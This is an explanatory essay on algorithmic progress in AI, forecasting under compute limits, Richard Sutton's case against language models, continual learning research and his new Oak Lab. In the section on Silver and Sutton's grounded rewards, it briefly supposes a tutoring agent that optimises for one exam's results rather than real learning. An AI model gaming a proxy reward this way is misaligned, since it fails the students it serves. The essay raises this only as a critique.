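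The 52% includes more than the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the release date in the formula stands for everything that changes over time apart from loss, including imitation data, longer answers and larger budgets for reinforcement learning. Open models also often learn from the answers of stronger models, as the small Qwen models did from R1, which a leading company can't do because it has no stronger model to learn from. But the estimate leaves out the large jump from GPT-4o to o1, because every model in the sample already reasons at length.

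### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers describe better algorithms by how much compute they save. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If the methods of one year need $C_{\text{old}}$ FLOPs to reach some level and those of the next year need only $C_{\text{new}}$, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

A gain of 3 means that a laboratory can get the same result with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to get a result that would otherwise take three times as much. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain.

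*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly algorithms improved, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of predictive performance halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency rose just under threefold a year. The study also found that growing compute contributed more to progress over that period than better algorithms did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. This later estimate relies on benchmark scores, so it can include improvements from post-training that an estimate based on prediction loss would miss.

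Compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for about 41% of the growth in effective compute under the lower estimate of algorithmic progress and 53% under the higher one.

Kaplan goes further, saying algorithmic progress has been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models from 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train. Grok 4 used about five times as much in 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 147, slightly below GPT-5, which came out a month later. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ FLOPs in a single run, even with no limit on its research.

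Anthropic still buys enormous amounts of compute, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The company needs it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

Calling some of these gains "algorithmic" is misleading, because the category includes anything that improves results without adding FLOPs, such as a cleaner set of web pages or a better collection of tasks written by accountants and lawyers. Part of the apparent progress in general methods may therefore be human knowledge that entered through the data. Nobody has published figures that would separate human knowledge from better methods at a leading laboratory.

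### Gains that appear only at large scale

Measuring algorithmic efficiency with a single number means assuming that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on the 2024 study, that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models, they found that these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimated from earlier papers that innovations they did not test contributed another factor of less than 10, which put the total under 100.

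Most of the missing gain depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of increasing size, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that it largely replaced, grew with compute. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, and most of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

The mathematics is simple if the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law. Suppose it falls as $C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where $b$ is larger. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old one needs compute proportional to $C^{b/a}$. The gain is the ratio of the two:

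$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If $b$ is 20% larger than $a$, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by $1{,}000^{0.2}$, or about 4. If the exponents are equal, the gain stays constant.

Hestness and colleagues had found that better networks had lower error but did not improve faster with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same for many of the innovations they tested. The transformer seems to be a rare exception, a human design that increased the return on each doubling of compute. That matters to the dispute over Sutton's essay, though the transformer also had less knowledge of language built in than its predecessors, as Sutton recommends.

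It also means that compute and algorithms can't be fully separated. In 2012 nobody could afford a training run large enough to get the transformer's full benefit. A researcher with a small budget might have tested it, seen a modest improvement and moved on. Similarly, a team limited to short runs would have rejected the larger batches that later raised ScaleRL's ceiling.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. The research behind Chinchilla, for example, used hundreds of training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers could run fewer new experiments at large scale, and some of the methods they found would save less compute than expected.

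Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines what this means for a "software intelligence explosion". In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips hardly changes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates the chance of this from a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of inputs to AI research}}$$

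If $r$ is above 1, each round of improvements makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows. Past data may overstate $r$, because the efficiency gains were measured while compute was growing, and compute would not grow much during such an explosion.

Davidson expects the error to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enormously in that time. In his invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOPs in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOPs to match the second model, a 3.3-fold gain. When the company tests the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of $10^{25}$ FLOPs, the 2025 algorithms need $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

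Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore $r$, by about a quarter. An estimated $r$ of 1.2 would become 0.91, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion. The correction is minor only if $r$ is well away from 1. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, so he asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

### What this does to forecasts

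Many forecasters predict what AI will be able to do by extrapolating the growth of training compute. Looking only at the size of training runs can lead them to underestimate progress, and would have missed what Anthropic achieved in 2026 with fairly small ones. But forecasters can also overestimate progress if they assume that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate even when growth in chips or spending slows.

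Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the second problem in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. They note that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive from this that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute.

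The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. Compute growth then slows to about 2.2-fold a year, half the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows 6.7-fold a year, which is 70% of the old pace on that scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, effective compute grows only 3.9-fold a year, half the old pace.

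Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute. In one case, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest. But their model assumes no software intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to estimate how likely one is. If AI systems can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments, the delay would be shorter. Kaplan's figures are consistent with the model, because a company's total research compute can grow quickly while its individual training runs stay small. The figures suggest that forecasters should track that total instead of the largest run.

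Rising efficiency also makes the compute thresholds in AI laws less useful over time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for their frontier-model rules at $10^{26}$ FLOPs of training compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold ten times lower. A lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but it would gradually become obsolete too.

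Forecasts can also be based on loss. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI connects a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate since February, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate from 2022 through 2025, it would reach them in 2028 and 2029, respectively. Which forecast is more accurate depends mostly on whether the recent drop was a one-time catch-up, as gw argues. The next few models should give a good indication.

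## Sutton's case against language models

Forecasts based on pretraining loss assume that a model becomes more capable as it gets better at predicting text people wrote. Many researchers who share this assumption see *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for it. Sutton disagrees with them, and explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

Sutton grants that language models use massive computation and improve with more of it, at least until the text runs out. But they also absorb a huge amount of human knowledge, and they improve as they absorb more. To him this looks like the early stage of the pattern in his 2019 essay, when building in human knowledge still helps. He expects language models to become another example of the bitter lesson when systems that learn from their own experience overtake them.

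### Imitation, goals and surprise

A language model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, which Sutton distinguishes from learning what happens in the world. An agent that pushes a glass off a table finds out whether it breaks, while a model trained on text learns what people tend to write about falling glasses. Patel objected that nobody could predict trillions of words without a good model of the world. Sutton replied that the network only mimics people, who do have such a model. This reply doesn't settle the objection, because text also contains laboratory measurements and the output of computer programs, and a network has to predict what happened to predict those well.

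His second complaint is that language models have no goal. He favors the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in his view, because the prediction has no effect on the text. He argues that without a goal, no answer is right or wrong, so human text cannot serve as prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and a learner needs some way to check the guess.

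Patel pointed out that reasoning models have a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, and had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he compared to planning, but said facts about the physical world have to be learned by observing consequences. His complaint therefore applies mainly to base models, because a verifiable reward defines a right answer in the sense he asks for.

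Sutton also objects that a language model stops learning once people start using it. Its weights (another name for its parameters) stay fixed even when a user says something the model would not have predicted, so Sutton says the model cannot really be surprised.

Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice it has always turned out badly, because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He admitted he was speculating about the reason. "Always" is too strong, because although AlphaGo Zero surpassed a program that had started from human games, AlphaStar needed human replays in every test DeepMind reported, and R1-Zero learned to reason by starting from a base model trained on human text. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson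 is an observation about seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy.

The two also disagreed about generalization. Sutton said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, solves the problems it is trained on, but nothing in it favors solutions that work on new ones. When a network does generalize well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did. The Procgen experiments suggest a less pessimistic view, because the same algorithm did much better on unseen levels when it trained on more levels. People had to supply the variety, but they did not have to design the solution.

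### The era of experience

Five months before the interview, Sutton had published a more detailed proposal with David Silver, his former student, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, agents mastered games with exact rules and rewards but could not move on to open-ended real-world problems. In the era of human data, language models gained enormous breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. An era of experience would combine that breadth with the ability to discover new knowledge.

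"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Sutton, mainly argues that the data has to improve as the agent does. A fixed collection of text cannot improve, but an agent meets more informative situations as it gets better at acting. The paper's example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

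Silver and Sutton want agents to live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, accepting a bad week if it led to a better year. They also want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. If someone bakes a cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, even though it comes from a person. An expert's rating of the recipe alone is a prejudgment, and an agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected. By this standard, the rubrics that laboratories use to grade legal memos are also prejudgments.

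A single signal such as heart rate would be a poor guide to anyone's health, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that combines many signals according to what the user asked for and changes the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This is a sensible answer to badly chosen rewards, but it may not be enough. They suggest exam results as a reward for teaching Spanish, and a tutor that learned from those results could become very good at preparing students for one exam. They admit that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

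Real experience is also much slower than self-play. A new drug still needs trials on people, and the agent has to wait for the results. Silver and Sutton mention that this could slow AI that improves itself, but it would equally slow their own method.

The paper is more favorable to language models than Sutton was in the interview. It treats DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign of the new era and says that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for it. Its claim that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing has held up poorly, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster less than a year later.

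### The big world hypothesis

When Patel asked how an agent could pick up everything an employee learns on the job, Sutton answered with the big world hypothesis. This is the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Nobody can teach a system in advance what a particular client likes or how a particular office works.

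A network with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Divided among eight billion people, that is 250 bytes per person, or about forty words, and leaves no room for general knowledge. Much of that information about each person would be out of date within a year. A small agent that keeps replacing what it knows with what it needs now could therefore do better in its own surroundings than a much larger one that learned everything beforehand.

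Researchers have tried to turn this into a problem they can study. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties for a test environment: extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best possible agent of limited size should never stop learning. Most benchmarks lack both. For example, an agent that has mastered Go can stop learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* objects that earlier work limited the agent's size by an arbitrary rule. It makes the agent part of the environment instead, so the world is larger than the agent however much the agent grows.

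The hypothesis is very plausible as a description of the world and a good argument against trying to rehearse every office task in a simulator. But it doesn't show that new knowledge has to go into the weights. A system with fixed weights could also look up what the client likes, if someone had written it down.

### How networks lose the ability to learn

The best technical evidence for Sutton's position is an experiment he helped run at the University of Alberta. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an ordinary network must learn one task after another. They were studying loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new gets worse at what it knew before.

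Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They took 1,000 classes, with 700 pictures of each, and made each task a choice between two classes. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. They reset the output layer for each task, but the rest of the network kept its weights. Since the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder than early ones, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network.

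On the early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no inner layers. This happened at every step size tested (the step size sets how far each update moves the weights) and with many other network designs and training methods.

The networks are made of units, small elements that add up their inputs and pass on a result. Over a long series of tasks, more and more units stopped contributing or came to duplicate one another, and some weights grew very large. A new network starts with small random weights and varied units, but ordinary training reduces that variety without restoring it.

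Continual backpropagation puts the variety back. It trains the network in the usual way but occasionally resets the least useful units. After each update, it revises the utility $u_i$ of unit $i$:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If the unit goes dormant, its output is zero and its utility shrinks by 1% per step. After 500 steps, its utility is under 1% of its former value.

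The algorithm gives a reset unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. OpenAI used the same trick when it enlarged OpenAI Five during training. Because the new unit also starts with a utility of zero, the algorithm protects it from another reset for a fixed number of updates. Resets are rare. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of a layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

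With this change, the network kept its ability to learn, apparently indefinitely, and did better than with any other method tested. A much older method, L2 regularization, also worked, and the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, as AlphaZero's training formula does. According to the paper's summary, only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. That claim is hard to reconcile with the L2 result, because L2 regularization injects nothing random.

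Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning. They used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An agent's behavior changes the data it learns from, so its task keeps shifting even when the environment stays the same. With continual backpropagation and a small L2 penalty, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

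These experiments don't show that large language models lose plasticity in the same way. A systematic test would have required thousands of times the compute of a single training run, so Dohare and colleagues used small networks. In a test on handwritten digits that needed less compute, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues also note that plasticity may not decline over a small number of tasks. Pretraining may cause less loss of plasticity because it mixes subjects together instead of presenting them one by one.

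In the picture test, restarting the output layer signals to the network that a new task has begun, and a real environment would not give that signal. A later paper, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), keeps that layer fixed throughout its own run of 2,000 tasks to make the comparison fairer.

The Nature study was not designed to test forgetting, which is a separate problem. In one experiment, the network never returned to old picture pairs, and in another, which added new classes five at a time, it kept training on the old ones. Sutton therefore goes further than the paper when he claims, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

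### A learning rule that was itself learned

People designed continual backpropagation, just as they designed PPO and GRPO. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, including Silver, had a computer find the learning rule instead.

An agent normally learns by reducing a loss, a formula that people wrote to combine its rewards and predictions. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a second network, the meta-network, which began with random weights and so produced a useless rule. They then trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. In simplified form, with $\theta$ for an agent's parameters and $\phi$ for those of the meta-network, the two levels of learning are

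$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta) \qquad \phi' = \phi + \beta \nabla_\phi J(\theta')$$

The first equation describes ordinary learning, in which the agent changes its parameters to reduce the loss $L_\phi$ that the meta-network defines. $J(\theta')$ is the reward the agent earns after that change. The second equation adjusts the meta-network so that the agent will earn more after the next round of learning. The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

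The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. With a hand-written algorithm, an agent predicts something definite, such as its future reward. Here the meta-network could give the predictions any use that helped, and some came to signal that a large reward was approaching.

Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to discover one rule, Disco57, which also worked in two collections of environments not used to discover it, one of them Procgen. They then added both collections to the training set to discover Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and training on more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reported only "non-trivial performance" on Atari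 for a rule learned from toy environments alone.

This is close to what Sutton recommended in 2019, when he asked researchers to build in only methods for finding structure. The learning rule, which experts used to design, now comes from a process that scales with compute. But people still chose the environments and the overall design of the two networks, one of which trains the other. The benchmarks were all games or simulated worlds, where a program can supply endless attempts and an exact reward. The meta-network also stops changing after the discovery phase, so the rule has the separate training phase that Sutton dislikes in language models.

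### Pretraining in place of evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, replied to the interview within a week. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) concedes that today's leading models involve people at every stage, from the pretraining text to the mixture of training environments. He also concedes that no one has an algorithm that could be put into the world and learn from experience alone.

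Karpathy doubts that anyone can soon build a system that learns from nothing. People who think it possible usually cite AlphaZero or animals. AlphaZero did learn Go from nothing, but Karpathy considers Go a harder version of tic-tac-toe, too simple and closed to be good evidence about the real world. Animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth because evolution has already given its brain a powerful starting point. It could never do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random.

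Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of parameters a reasonable starting point before reinforcement learning. Without that starting point, an agent may never earn any reward.

Patel objected when he interviewed Karpathy later that month. According to thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argued that evolution had to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, which is too little to hold much knowledge, so it must mostly have passed on an algorithm for acquiring knowledge. A trillion-parameter model holds nearly 700 times as much data. Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said that he aims to build useful things and that pretraining is the method people have. The zebra shows that evolution also supplies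 some ready-made skill, so the comparison with pretraining is fair for walking but much weaker for facts about French history.

Sutton's own appeal to animals has the opposite weakness. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel answered with Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed that this happens but called it a small addition to trial and error. That may be true of squirrels, but most of what people want from AI, such as medicine or software, depends on accumulated culture.

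Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" because they are imperfect copies of what humanity has written. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. He sees a sizable chance that he is wrong.

### Learning without changing the weights

Language models do learn something while people use them. A user can teach a model a new task with a few examples in the prompt, and an agent can keep a file of notes for its next session. Karpathy thinks Sutton never properly answered this point. TeamDay's *Andrej Karpathy* reports his comparison of the weights of Meta's Llama 3 with its context, the text it is currently working with. The model holds 320 kilobytes of information for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights store for each token of training data.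 Karpathy calls what is in the weights a hazy recollection and compares the context to working memory.

Silver and Sutton's paper supports him here. A footnote defines reinforcement learning as trial and error by any means, including adapting within a context to feedback from the environment. By that definition, an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else is learning from experience. In the interview, however, Sutton insisted that new knowledge should go into the weights.

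*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) develops the reply into a research program. Qiu argues that deployed systems often fail because relevant information, such as the latest version of a file, never reaches the model, and proposes devoting more resources to finding, storing and selecting such information. As models improve, they should need fewer hand-written rules for arranging their context, as the bitter lesson would predict, but they will still need a way to get facts that did not exist during training. The paper reports no new experiments but cites earlier work in which a smaller model with a large store of documents beat a larger model without one, for the same training compute.

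Context is a partial answer to Sutton. It works for knowledge that someone can write down, such as a client's preferences or a company's filing system. It works much less well for a biologist's ability to tell a macrophage from a speck, and Qiu acknowledges that tacit knowledge is hard to put into text. Notes also accumulate, and a model can read only a limited number at once. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy said it would take about a decade to work through the shortcomings of agents, including their lack of continual learning.

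Training a model's weights on one skill after another has worked better than Sutton's remarks would suggest, at least over short sequences. Xi and colleagues trained a model on shopping and then on crafting, and it forgot very little. But they trained it on only two tasks, and the networks in the Nature study also did well on their second task.

Silver and Sutton wrote that human data can't contain new theorems, and that agents trained in the human-centered way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". In 2026, after the interview, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Sutton can fairly say that reinforcement learning contributed a lot to such agents, and that he had already made an exception for mathematics. The view that human text was the wrong place to start is harder to defend, since nobody has produced a comparable result without it. The better test of his view is work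 that depends on facts an agent can learn only while doing it.

### Oak Lab

Sutton is now trying to build an alternative. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed, a former student, left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In the Sequoia interview, the founders said it should have a trillion parameters and called synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection fits the big world hypothesis, because a simulator can generate only what its builders thought to include. Sutton was a little more generous to language models than when he spoke with Patel, and said they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

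The company takes its name from OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, an architecture that Sutton proposed. An option is an action that extends over time, such as walking to the station, which takes thousands of small movements. According to *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), an OaK agent builds a model of its environment while it runs and uses that model to predict where its options will lead. It can then plan a journey as a few large steps. The agent learns these predictions from everything it observes as well as from its reward, so it would not be limited to one bit of information per attempt.

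Oak Lab's 20-watt power target is extremely ambitious. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which together draw up to 17,500 watts, almost 900 times the target. The agent would also have to learn as well as answer. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes 20 watts as a level the lab hopes to reach one day.

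Sutton and his colleagues have shown that small networks can keep learning through thousands of simple tasks and that a simulated ant can keep learning to walk. The trillion-parameter agent is still a goal. To make the case against language models, Oak Lab would need to give a much larger system an unfamiliar job and show that it keeps improving for months, remembers what it learned at the start, and ends up ahead of a language model with a good set of notes.
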